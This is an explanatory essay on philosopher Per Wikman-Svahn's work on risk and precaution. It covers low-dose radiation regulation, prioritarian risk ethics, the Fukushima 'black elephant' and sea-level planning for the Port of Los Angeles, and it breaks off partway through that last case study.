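# Per Wikman-Svahn on precaution and the ethics of acting on uncertain risks

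## Per Wikman-Svahn's work and the problem of uncertain risk

Per Wikman-Svahn is a philosopher of risk at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Philosophers of risk study what a risk is, who may expose others to one, and what people ought to do about a danger before they know how large it is. Wikman-Svahn has mostly worked on these problems through practical cases, first radiation protection and nuclear accidents, and later rising seas. His writings bear on precaution, the practice of acting against a harm that nobody has yet proved, although the word appears in none of his titles.

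### Career and range of work

In a KTH interview, *He examines adaptations in society to climate change* (2021), Wikman-Svahn recalls becoming interested in philosophy while studying in Linköping, then working as an engineer for a few years before moving into the field. KTH's *Dissertations*, a list of the philosophy division's theses, includes his 2006 licentiate thesis (for a Swedish research degree below the doctorate) and his 2012 doctoral thesis, *Ethical Aspects of Radiation Risk Management*.

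Radiation regulators face ethical problems that other regulators can often postpone. They know of no dose at which the risk is zero, so whatever exposure limit they set, they are deciding that some risk is acceptable. The people exposed may also not be the ones who benefit. Wikman-Svahn's thesis covered very small doses, how to compare different ways of distributing doses, and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster.

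After his doctorate he worked at FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where he turned to the risks of climate change. Since 2015 he has worked at KTH on how towns can adapt to rising seas. He and his colleagues tested planning methods from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in Sweden. He told KTH that the law was one obstacle. The best and cheapest solutions often leave room to change course later, but Swedish planning law gives little support to such plans, and building today for the worst case usually looks too expensive.

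The publications on his staff page, KTH's *Per Wikman Svahn*, range more widely than this. They include a 2015 article on a plausible worst case for antibiotic resistance in Sweden and a 2022 article on how value judgements enter estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He sits on the scientific council of Riskkollegiet, the Swedish risk academy, and on the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' national committee for radiation protection research. He also teaches the philosophy of risk, including a course for working professionals. According to KTH's *Docent lecture* (2023), he was due to lecture in September 2023 on values, uncertainty and black swans (roughly, extreme events that nobody expected) for admission as docent, a senior Swedish academic qualification.

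A smaller part of his work concerns new technology. According to *Per Wikman-Svahn*, a biography on the website of SRPoiSE, a group for socially engaged philosophy of science and engineering, he has researched emerging technologies and autonomous systems. His publications include a 2010 article on socially disruptive technological change and a 2014 article on future robots for civil protection. Searches in Swedish and English found no published position of his on advanced AI, so any application of his arguments to it is an inference that he might not accept.

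### The standard view of risk

Much of Wikman-Svahn's ethical work starts from a view of risk that he considers incomplete. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom, 2018) describes this view, which defines a risk as a probability and an unwanted consequence and holds that nothing else about it matters. Its rule is to choose the policy that maximises expected utility, which analysts calculate by multiplying the well-being that each possible outcome would bring by the outcome's probability and adding up the results for everyone affected. Engineers apply this definition in probabilistic risk analysis, for instance in the energy, chemical and aerospace industries. Economists apply something close to the rule in cost–benefit analysis, which regulators use for workplace safety, traffic and pollution.

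In ordinary speech the word "risk" is much looser. Sven Ove Hansson, a KTH philosopher who has written several papers with Wikman-Svahn, distinguishes five meanings in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) and illustrates them with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers run, smoking is itself a health risk, and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. Professional risk analysts usually mean an expected value, the probability of the unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of "risk" for such a number to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants.

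Applied to harms, the number is the expected harm: the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, summed over everyone exposed. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom take an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In a population of 20 million, each person faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. The expected harm is

20,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 40 deaths.

Suppose a policy cuts each person's risk to 1 in a million. The expected harm falls to 20 deaths, so the policy prevents 20 deaths on average, and a cost–benefit analyst would weigh those 20 prevented deaths against its cost. If another policy prevented 25 deaths for the same money and had no other effects, it would be the better choice on the standard view.

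The method counts every person exposed and lets officials compare hazards that have little else in common. Wikman-Svahn wants to preserve these strengths. He and Lindblom insist that it should matter whether ten people or ten million face a given small risk, and they fault the philosopher Carl Cranor, a leading critic of the standard view, for leaving such considerations off his list of what makes a risk acceptable.

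The same expected harm can describe very different situations. An expected harm of 20 deaths arises when 20 million people each run a risk of one in a million, when 200 workers each run a risk of one in ten, or when a town of 20,000 lives beside a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill everybody in the town. Expected harm is the same in all three cases. Before agreeing that the cases are equivalent, most people would want to know whether the workers had any choice, who profits from the plant, and where the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from.

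Cranor responds to cases like these by looking to replace the standard view with an ethical theory that does not judge policies by their overall consequences. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom still add up consequences, but they give extra weight to people who are badly off and take account of who is responsible for a risk. Their approach deals with the first two worries, about choice and about who gains, but not the third, because even a fairer formula needs probabilities.

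### Known probabilities, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of "decision under risk" only when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and of uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or known too imprecisely. Hansson points out that, taken strictly, almost nothing outside a textbook counts as risk, apart from fair dice and coins. Most other decisions fall under uncertainty, and people who treat them as decisions under risk have simplified the problem, often for good reasons.

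His example comes from Wikman-Svahn's own field. Only someone who is absolutely certain that current estimates of the effects of low-dose radiation are accurate can treat exposure as a matter of known probabilities, however precise those estimates are. Hansson adds that for an outsider, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. Experts have been wrong before, so it is not irrational for an outsider to allow for another mistake.

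The 2018 article deals with risks near the dice-and-coins end of the range. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom show how their theory would work in practice with health policies that affect a smoker and a non-smoker, and they assume that the policy-maker knows the expected utility of each option. They defend this assumption for "statistically significant health risks in large populations". It is reasonable for smoking, since millions of people have smoked and researchers have counted the deaths, but researchers have no comparable record for estimating the height of the sea at a particular harbour a century from now.

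Followers of Bayesian decision theory would object to any line between risk and uncertainty. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a rational person can attach to every statement, including statements about the harbour. Uncertainty then becomes risk, and the standard calculation can go ahead. Hansson answers that people cannot manage such a large web of probabilities, so they take most things for granted and reopen a question when the stakes rise. A man who has checked a revolver will say he knows it is empty. But if somebody points it at his head and asks permission to pull the trigger, he will refuse and start talking about probabilities. Hansson considers this rational for a creature with limited powers of thought.

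This reply is about people, and it does not refute the Bayesian ideal for a reasoner without such limits. But a planning office has those limits, and its decisions also require agreement among several parties who may hold different beliefs.

That further difficulty is part of what researchers call deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Under ordinary uncertainty, engineers might not know whether a new type of bridge will fail once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000, yet agree on how bridges fail and which tests would narrow the range. They can run the calculation at both ends and see whether the decision changes. Under deep uncertainty, experts may disagree about the model that would produce such a range, leaving them no agreed range to use. Or they may accept the same forecast and disagree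 about what would count as a loss.

In the 2021 interview, Wikman-Svahn describes how such a situation arises in climate adaptation. Scientists do not know exactly how the global climate will respond to more greenhouse gases, and they know less about how the climate will change in any single place. The outcome also depends on how far governments will cut emissions, which depends on economic and technical change. More measurement can reduce the scientific uncertainty but can do little about the political uncertainty, which comes from decisions that nobody has made yet. Meanwhile, planners have to decide where to put railways and housing districts, and he expects these choices to shape communities for hundreds of years.

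He advises being open about uncertainty. He and his colleagues run workshops in which municipal decision-makers work through scenarios and ask what they would do. He told KTH that the participants seem relieved, since people who pretend to know more than they do are left with a gnawing sense that there is something they have not thought about. This is his own impression, and it doesn't show that the workshops lead to better decisions, but it suggests that officials can acknowledge what they don't know without becoming unable to act.

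### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Without a trustworthy probability, the standard rule gives no firm answer, and officials need another guide. The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before science has established the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the basic idea as "better safe than sorry" and traces part of its appeal to past failures of regulation, using asbestos as an example. Authorities disregarded the possible harm because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

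The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay protection. A consensus conference in Oslo adopted a version for radiation protection in October 2001, and the International Union of Radioecology reproduced the text (IUR, 2015). The conference called for measures to reduce the potential risk "within reasonable cost constraints" where a product or activity may seriously harm people or the environment and there is significant uncertainty about the probability of harm.

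The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In *Den reaktionära försiktigheten* ("Reactionary caution"), a Swedish polemic against European chemicals policy, the columnist Alexander Sanchez bluntly describes it as meaning that opponents of an action no longer have to prove that it does harm in order to stop it, and its supporters must instead prove that it does none before they may begin. Sanchez is attacking the principle, and he has picked a version that is easy to attack, since nobody can prove the complete absence of harm. A defender could leave the duty to produce evidence with the proponent but ask for less, such as passing a set of tests to an agreed standard.

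The two forms differ most clearly when there is hardly any evidence. Suppose nobody has tested a new industrial chemical. Under the weak form, the chemical can be sold because a regulator needs some sign of danger before acting. Under the strong form, the missing tests count against the manufacturer, and the chemical stays off the market until somebody does them. Once a few worrying studies exist, the practical difference shrinks, because a supporter of either form can then justify restrictions.

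Swedish law sets a low threshold for how strong the signs of danger must be. The Environmental Code of 1998, quoted in Michanek's *The Precautionary Principle in Sweden*, requires people to take precautions "as soon as there is cause to assume" that an activity may damage health or the environment. Michanek dates the country's precautionary approach back to 1941. According to *Precautionary measures in need of an update* (2017), a news item from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, Hansson, writing about genetically modified crops, asks for scientifically credible evidence of a potential danger rather than mere guesses, though the evidence need not be conclusive.

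A believer in expected utility can accept much of this. If a chemical has a one in ten chance of killing 200 people, the expected harm is 20 deaths, and it would be a mistake to count the harm as zero until it is proven. The strong form is harder to reconcile with expected utility, because the benefits that people lose while they wait for proof also count.

Wikman-Svahn has not made the precautionary principle a main subject. No title in KTH's *Publications by Per Wikman Svahn* mentions it, and he and Lindblom do not discuss it in their 2018 article. His colleague Per Sandin wrote KTH's theses on the principle, in 2002 and 2004. Wikman-Svahn's closest approach to a precautionary verdict on a technology may be a 2016 chapter with Patrik Baard on geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. They asked whether a world that fails to cut its emissions has a duty to engineer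 the climate instead. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, they concluded that geoengineering cannot be justified, partly because of risk.

His work on precaution therefore offers arguments about the problems that the precautionary principle is supposed to solve. One is whether a regulator may ignore a risk that is tiny for each person when millions of people carry it. Another is how to prepare for a disaster so rare that nobody can put a believable probability on it. A third is who has to produce the evidence before a new technology comes into use, and whose position should prevail if nobody ever produces it.

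## Small risks to many people and who should carry them

Regulators of ionising radiation often have to decide about doses so low that nobody can observe their effects. One proposal is to exempt doses below a certain level from the rules, however many people receive them. Specialists were debating such ideas by 2000. In April of that year, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), its radiation protection committee held extensive discussions about a concept called controllable dose with Roger Clarke, chairman of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations are the usual starting point for national rules. A working party then reviewed both that concept and the use of collective dose, the sum of the doses that everyone in a group receives.

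Wikman-Svahn answered the proposal in a 2004 article that later became part of his doctoral thesis. He argued that regulators should exclude small doses only case by case, and only if the expected harm stays small. Because expected harm grows with the number of people exposed, a regulator might ignore a dose that reaches a thousand people but have to control the same dose if it reaches a hundred million.

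### Ten microsieverts to 100 million people

His condition calls for an estimate of harm at doses where nobody has measured any. Regulators get one from the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no dose so small that the risk is zero. Suppose 100 million people each receive 10 microsieverts. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, and people in Britain get about 2,300 microsieverts a year from natural sources. The calculation is

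100,000,000 × 0.00001 sieverts = 1,000 person-sieverts

1,000 × 0.055 = 55 cancers.

The coefficient of 5.5% per sievert covers only cancer. *Low doses of ionising radiation* (Harrison, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the ICRP's 2007 value as 5.7% for a population of all ages, with hereditary effects making up less than 3% of that total. Both percentages measure "detriment", for which the ICRP adjusted the number of cancers for deaths, illness and lost years of life, so the 55 are weighted cases. For deaths alone, the ICRP's round figure is 5% per sievert, or 50 deaths here.

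The ICRP had also halved the solid cancer risk found in atomic bomb survivors before applying it to low doses. Recent pooled studies of British, French and American nuclear workers do not support the halving, and without it the estimate would be nearly twice as high. Harrison and colleagues think it is too early to draw conclusions from those studies, because the data contain unexplained patterns.

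Supporters of exclusion have good reasons to distrust numbers like these. The good evidence of extra cancers comes from doses above about 50 to 100 millisieverts, at least 5,000 times the dose in the example. Harrison and colleagues expect that there will never be direct evidence at around 10 millisieverts or below, because statistical noise would hide any small excess. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, which would be 20 million deaths among 100 million people. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 4,000 in either direction, so no study of death rates could find 50 extra deaths.

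They also argue from limited resources. Higson (2007), in *The Australasian Radiation Protection Society's Position Statement on Risks from Low Levels*, sets out a policy that would automatically exempt business activities causing about 10 microsieverts a year or less if a serious accident is unlikely. On this view, controls at that level waste resources and restrict freedom for no good reason. In separate comments on the international system, the society goes much further and suggests ending all regulation of planned exposures below perhaps 1 to 5 millisieverts. It wants spending on radiation control to be in line with what other industries spend on comparable risks.

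The risk to any one person does look negligible. On the linear model, 10 microsieverts carries about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of cancer. COMARE, a British government advisory committee, makes a similar comparison in its *Statement on low dose* (2025). In 1977 the ICRP suggested that an imposed risk becomes acceptable to the public somewhere between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. Those risks correspond to doses of around 10 to 100 microsieverts.

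However, a risk that is trivial for each person need not be trivial in total. If the linear model is right, dozens of people in the example will get cancer because of the exposure, and their cancers will be as serious as any others, even though nobody will ever know who they are. A blanket exclusion also doesn't account for how doses from different sources add up. A person exposed to a hundred sources of 10 microsieverts a year each would receive one millisievert a year, the ICRP's dose limit for members of the public.

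A biological argument also supports the linear model. Harrison and colleagues explain that at a dose of about one milligray of gamma rays (roughly one millisievert), each cell receives one radiation track on average. At a fifth of that dose, fewer than 2% of cells receive more than one. Lowering the dose further mainly reduces the number of cells hit and hardly changes what happens inside each of them, so the effect should fall in proportion to the dose. The argument is weaker if cells defend themselves better at low doses. Higson cites animal experiments in which low doses appeared to strengthen such defences, and thinks the net effect on people could even be beneficial.

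Others object to the calculation itself. The Australasian society holds that nobody should use collective dose to predict numbers of fatal cancers when the individual doses are below some tens of millisieverts, since the true risk there may be zero. That is a good reason not to announce that a discharge "will kill 50 people". It is a weaker objection to Wikman-Svahn's condition, because an expected value can take the possibility of zero risk into account. A regulator who gives the linear model an even chance of being right, and otherwise assumes no effect, would expect about 27 cancers instead of 55. The society's position is also compatible with some reasoning of this kind, since the society uses the standard coefficient to set controls at low doses, as a precaution, and allows suitably weighted collective doses to play a part in choosing between protective measures.

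Wikman-Svahn's answer is reasonable as a principle, but it gives regulators no threshold for how small an expected harm has to be, and case-by-case decisions take time and money. An expected 55 cancers would not by itself justify a ban, but it would be a reason to ask what reducing the dose would cost.

The ICRP was also moving away from a single dose criterion. Its draft *The Scope of Radiological Protection Regulations* (2006) treats about 10 microsieverts a year as a trivial dose, but recommends that regulators decide exemptions by looking at each situation and at whether control is worth the resources, rather than mainly by individual dose. In the draft, this flexibility mostly loosens the criterion, up to about one millisievert a year for some natural materials, whereas Wikman-Svahn's condition could also tighten it when very many people are exposed.

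### The American review of the linear model

In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the linear model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The order also covered the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires them to make reasonable reductions even when doses are already below the legal limits.

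The NRC published its proposal in July 2026 and kept the linear model. It found no alternative ready for use in regulation and no scientific consensus on a threshold. One analysis it cites suggests that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts. The NRC had already rejected three petitions against the model in 2021, because it saw no compelling evidence for the petitioners' claim that low doses are good for people.

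The proposal would remove ALARA, though. According to the NRC, the test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that operators make every dose reduction they could, whatever the benefit. A "graded approach" would replace it, with stricter measures as a person's dose passes fixed levels on the way to the limit. Industry would save about $9.5 million a year, according to the draft analysis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the commission confirmed the science and weakened the protection anyway. The dose limits would generally stay the same, although operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

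Comments closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) schedule lists the final rule for 17 February 2027, so ALARA still applies to the commission's licensees in December 2026. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

The proposed graded approach depends on individual doses, and that is its most important feature for the problem Wikman-Svahn raised in 2004. The traditional aim, as the NRC describes it, includes keeping down the number of people exposed, but the definition of the graded approach refers only to how close a dose comes to the limit. Read literally, it gives no reason to reduce a very small dose further, whether ten people receive it or ten million.

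### Choice, control and knowledge

The same total dose can be distributed among people in different ways, so adding up doses answers only part of the ethical question. In 2006 Wikman-Svahn, the philosopher Martin Peterson and Hansson published a formal framework for comparing distributions of dose. They used preference logic, which studies the rules that statements of the form "this is better than that" should obey, to state principles from radiation protection, moral philosophy and welfare economics in the same terms and analyse their formal properties.

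Suppose two workers could receive 4 millisieverts each, or one could receive 7 and the other none. The first option has a lower maximum dose but a higher total, so a rule to minimise both doesn't determine which to choose.

The 2018 theory of Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom, which also weighs how badly off people are and who is responsible for a risk, starts from Carl Cranor's list of nine considerations. Six of them concern choice:

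- whether people take a risk or others impose it on them
- whether the risk belongs to private life or comes from public policy
- how much control people have over it
- whether it comes from nature or from human activity
- whether people can identify it
- whether they accept it voluntarily.

The remaining three are the relationship between whoever creates a risk and whoever bears it, the size and probability of the harms and benefits, and the place of the activity in a person's life. A committed mountaineer, for example, may accept the risks of a steep climb more readily than those of driving to the supermarket.

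Cranor thinks such considerations fit best with duty-based ethics or with contractualism, roughly the view that people should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom reply that a theory based on consequences can include all nine. On their account, the six points about choice come down to one idea: people bear some responsibility for risks they chose to run, and none for risks they had no say in. The other three concern what to count when adding up consequences.

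This works well for control and knowledge, but less well for the relationship between the people involved. A contractualist could say that a factory owner who endangers the neighbours owes them a justification, even if the neighbours are rich and the total benefit is large. The theory does let responsibility decide who pays. If two people are equally well off and one has created a risk to both, that person should bear the cost of protection. But a duty to pay for protection is different from a duty not to impose the risk.

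Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom borrow a distinction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to decide when people are responsible. "Option luck" is the result of a gamble that a person could have anticipated and declined, and "brute luck" is all other luck. They set two conditions for responsibility, enough control and enough knowledge. Someone who takes a dangerous job to survive has little real control. Someone who did not know that an option existed, or could not have known its dangers, has not gambled. How much control and knowledge is enough remains a value judgement.

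### How the formula works

The theory is called responsibility-catering prioritarianism, a name coined by the philosopher Richard Arneson. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and this version also takes responsibility into account. Standard cost–benefit analysis gives no extra weight to the worse off. Suppose money measures well-being, and an official can save either a rich person from losing $200 or a poor person from losing $150. Under the standard method, the official should protect the rich person. If the poor person's loss counts double, it is equivalent to a $300 loss, and the official should prevent it instead.

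In the general formula, each person's utility, a numerical measure of well-being, goes through a function g. This function always rises, but more and more slowly. The square root is an example. Take two people with utilities of 3 and 1, and one extra unit to give away:

Help the better-off person: √4 + √1 = 3.00

Help the worse-off person: √3 + √2 ≈ 3.15.

The higher total is better, so the unit should go to the worse-off person. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom use this example but name the wrong policy as better. Their own inequality implies that the worse-off person should get the unit, as their theory requires.

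Responsibility enters by replacing a person's expected utility with v, the utility that the person could normally expect given the circumstances outside their control. The value of a policy is then

W = Σ g(v),

summed over everyone affected. Their main illustration has Jack, a non-smoker with a utility of 90, and Jill, a smoker with 70. A general health programme would give each of them 4 more units, and a programme for smoking-related disease would give Jill 8 and Jack nothing. With the square root as g, the ranking depends on what Jill could normally have expected:

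| Assumption about Jill | Starting level used for Jill | General programme (Jack, Jill) | Smokers' programme (Jack, Jill) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility plays no part | 70 | 94, 74 | 90, 78 | Smokers' programme |
| She is fully responsible for the gap | 90 | 94, 94 | 90, 98 | General programme |
| A disability she was born with accounts for half the gap | 80 | 94, 84 | 90, 88 | Smokers' programme |

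One could object, looking at the middle row, that the theory is harsh on people who take risks. Under the smokers' programme, Jill's real level would be 78, well below Jack's 90. Yet the formula puts her at 98 and ranks her as better off than Jack, because it no longer includes her illness, even though the illness is just as bad as before.

Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom stress that the example is not an argument for treating smokers in any particular way, and they accept that biology or social circumstances may largely explain why people smoke. They also suggest that responsibility might be irrelevant in some areas of policy. Health care could be one, because perhaps it should be equally available to everyone. A country's energy system could be another, because no ordinary person deserves one system rather than another. The theory could then be much less harsh in practice than it first appears.

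This reply makes the theory more humane, but the formula cannot determine which areas should be exempt, so the authors have to bring in a separate theory of justice. They look to John Rawls's work on the basic institutions of society and leave the details to further research.

### Testing the theory on Lenman's example

James Lenman's case of 20 million people and 40 expected deaths is also a test of how the theory handles small but unequal risks. Policy A cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Policy B lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom use the case to show that an ethical theory of risk has to weigh efficiency against equality, but they do not apply their own formula to it.

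Doing so requires a choice of g. They mention the Atkinson function, common in welfare economics:

W = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ u^(1 − γ).

The parameter γ sets the degree of inequality aversion. Near zero the function is almost utilitarian, at 0.5 it ranks policies as the square root does, and as γ grows without limit the worst-off person gets absolute priority. Suppose that everyone is equally well off otherwise and equally free of responsibility, and let a person's utility be their probability of survival. The two policies are then equally good when

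20e^x = 19e^(x/19) + e^(10x), where x = (γ − 1)/1,000,000.

The solution is x ≈ 0.128. Policy A is better only if γ exceeds roughly 130,000.

The number is so large because nobody in Lenman's example is badly off in terms of their chance of survival. Compared with Policy A, Policy B prevents 18 deaths among the 19 million and causes 9 more among the million. Policy A is therefore better only if extra risk to the minority counts about twice as much as reduced risk to the majority. But each person in the minority still has a 99.999% chance of survival, so setting γ to 2 raises the weight on their interests by only about 0.002%. For any ordinary degree of inequality aversion, the theory therefore favours Policy B, as the utilitarian calculation does.

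Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, distinguishes giving priority to people with poor prospects from giving it to people who end up badly off. The calculation above applies g to prospects. If g applies to final outcomes instead, Policy B still wins at any value of γ, because each person ends up either alive or dead, every death counts the same, and Policy B has fewer expected deaths. Defending Policy A would require a function much more sensitive to small differences in survival chances, or a separate objection to raising one group's risk for the benefit of another.

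Existing disadvantage makes much more difference. If the million people are half as well off as everyone else, and death counts as zero utility, the policies are about equal at γ = 2 and Policy A is better above that. Below γ = 1, being disadvantaged counts against them, because a badly off person has less well-being to lose by dying and the extra weight given to the badly off is too small to make up for it. The article's own illustration uses the square root, which falls in this range, so Policy B would look even better there if the people who bore the extra risk were poor.

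## Rare disasters whose probability nobody knows

Regulators can roughly estimate the harm from a small dose of radiation using a model that links dose to cancer. They have no model as simple for a tsunami that might strike a particular nuclear plant once in a thousand years, or for the height of the sea at a particular port in 2100. Wikman-Svahn has written about both tsunami risk and future sea levels, beginning with the Fukushima disaster.

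### Fukushima as a black elephant

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. About 45 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all but one of the emergency generators in service. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

Some commentators called the Fukushima nuclear accident a black swan, an extreme event that nobody could have foreseen. Shrader-Frechette (2011), in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events*, quotes the Japanese Atomic Energy Commission as calling it "unpredictable". In the same journal issue, Möller and Wikman-Svahn (2011), in *Black Elephants and Black Swans of Nuclear Safety*, replied that people already knew about the hazards of large earthquakes and tsunamis. They introduced the term "black elephant" for a high-impact event outside regular expectations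 that people ignore despite evidence for it.

The label affects what people should learn from the accident. If nobody could have foreseen the flood, the best defence is general resilience against surprises, but if people ignored evidence, companies and regulators need to change how they handle it. Part of the disagreement is only about words. Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, a report for the Norwegian oil and gas industry, applies the term to events people had ignored as well as to those they had never thought of, so an event could be both a black swan and a black elephant.

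The evidence of tsunami risk at Fukushima was fairly specific. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), the plant's owner, TEPCO, originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached that coast from Chile in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, which was higher than the plant's seawater pumps, but the regulator never reviewed the new estimate. Meanwhile, Japanese researchers were finding layers of sediment from massive tsunamis that had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869.

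In 2008 TEPCO simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake. The preliminary results reportedly suggested that a 9-metre tsunami could run up the slope to more than 15 metres above sea level, and the main buildings stood at 10 metres. TEPCO doubted the simulations and planned to check them with Japan's society of civil engineers, but apparently never did. It told the regulator about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the real tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres across much of the site.

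The flood therefore fits the definition of a black elephant well. The earthquake fits it less well because its magnitude of 9.0 surprised seismologists, who had predicted a 99% probability of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the area within 30 years.

Shrader-Frechette also rejects the black-swan label, but because she thinks meltdowns are common. She counts 26 in roughly 50 years, divides by the world's 442 reactors and gets a probability of about 6%. But her 26 include eight submarines, a ship and early experimental reactors, which do not belong with the 442 power plants, and the 6% is not a yearly risk. Acton and Hibbs count two major releases of radiation from civilian plants, or one per 7,500 years of reactor operation. Neither figure gives the chance of a tsunami at one site on the Japanese coast.

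### The problem of hindsight

Warnings are easy to pick out after a disaster. Acton and Hibbs admit this, and they write only that better practice "might" have predicted the tsunami. Plant owners have to keep reviewing new geophysical studies without knowing which ones will matter. Möller and Wikman-Svahn's definition doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so it is much easier to apply after a disaster than before one.

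Reacting to every warning also has drawbacks. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) discuss an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from Antarctic ice. They argue that acting too early on new results can lead to badly chosen defences and "whiplash" for planners. In their view, a scientific claim should support near-term action only after a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough.

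However, it can be right to act on a warning that will probably not come true. If a massive tsunami strikes a coast once in a thousand years, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one. Its owners would be right to move their emergency generators uphill if that cost far less than 4% of the damage from a meltdown, even though 24 out of 25 such plants would never be hit and their owners might conclude that the geologists had worried them needlessly.

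The Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles south of Fukushima, shows how much a modest precaution can achieve. Its owner had built a wall around two seawater pump pits and was still sealing the pits against water when the tsunami came. Water entered the unfinished pit and disabled one pump, but the finished pit stayed dry, so two of the three emergency generators kept their cooling.

So when we receive a warning, it is useful to know how likely the disaster would have to be for the precaution to be worth its cost. Wikman-Svahn later helped apply this test to rising seas.

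### Worst cases, probabilities and robust decisions

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018), by Sriver, Lempert, Wikman-Svahn and a fourth author, compares three ways of planning for an extreme event.

The simplest approach is to choose a worst case and design for it. Nobody has to agree on probabilities, builders get a clear number, and if extra protection is cheap, it hardly matters if the number is too high. But the number is hard to choose. In 2013 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under its highest emissions scenario, with a roughly one in three chance of a result outside that range. Emissions could also exceed the scenario, and adding new mechanisms to ice-sheet models can radically change the results. A worst case that is too low leads to overconfidence, while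 one that is too high wastes money. Even a well-chosen worst case gives little guidance on how much to spend preparing for it.

The probabilistic approach applies the standard expected-utility calculation to the whole range of possible sea levels. Sriver and colleagues agree that this method is more streamlined when the probabilities are trustworthy, but they doubt that they are for sea-level rise. Most projections hold only for a given emissions scenario. Experts tend to be overconfident, even about physical constants such as the speed of light, and their estimates of sea-level rise have moved further apart as research has advanced. A single probability curve also doesn't distinguish a well-tested estimate from a guess, so a decision may depend heavily on the guess without anybody noticing.

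Someone who favors using probabilities can reply that analysts can also represent uncertainty about the curve itself. Sriver and colleagues acknowledge such methods but prefer to start from the decision.

In Robust Decision Making, their preferred approach, analysts first find the futures in which a plan fails and then consider whether those futures are likely enough to justify changing it. This suits deep uncertainty because people who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do. It takes more computation and human judgement than a probabilistic analysis, and it usually doesn't rank the options.

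### The Port of Los Angeles study

High-voltage lines run beneath the port's twenty container terminals, about 2.8 metres above mean sea level. The largest departure from mean sea level in a century of local records was about 1.5 metres, so there was no urgent danger, but raising a terminal is much cheaper during a major upgrade than at any other time. The study therefore examined whether the port should pay an extra 1% of the cost of a 2020 upgrade to "harden" a terminal, making it practically invulnerable to the sea for the rest of its life.

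If the port did not harden the terminal and flooding became too frequent, it would have to carry out the next upgrade early and lose the remaining value of the old terminal. As a share of the upgrade cost, the saving from hardening is

S = e^(−dτ) × (L − τ)/L − c.

Here L is the terminal's life in years, τ is the number of years until flooding forces an upgrade, c is the cost of hardening, and d is the discount rate, which makes future losses count for less than present ones and which the study set at 5%. If flooding never forces an early upgrade, the port loses c.

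A simplified case, which is not from the study, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the terminal will last 60 years and there are only two possible futures: either flooding forces an upgrade in year 30 or it never does. The loss that hardening would avoid is

e^(−0.05 × 30) × 30/60 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11% of the upgrade cost. Hardening costs 1%, so it pays if the bad future has a probability above about 9%. The answer depends strongly on timing:

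| Year of forced upgrade | Loss avoided, as a share of upgrade cost | Probability above which hardening pays |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35% | 3% |
| 30 | 11% | 9% |
| 45 | 2.6% | 38% |

The threshold also depends on the discount rate. For a forced upgrade in year 30, it falls from 9% to under 4% if the rate is 2% instead of 5%. The choice of rate is partly a value judgement about how much weight to give the future, and here it affects the threshold almost as much as whether the flooding comes 15 years sooner.

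The real study had many more futures. Sriver and colleagues assumed that they could describe the part of sea-level rise that follows past trends with ordinary probabilities, which they fitted to two centuries of observations. They varied five other quantities as deeply uncertain:

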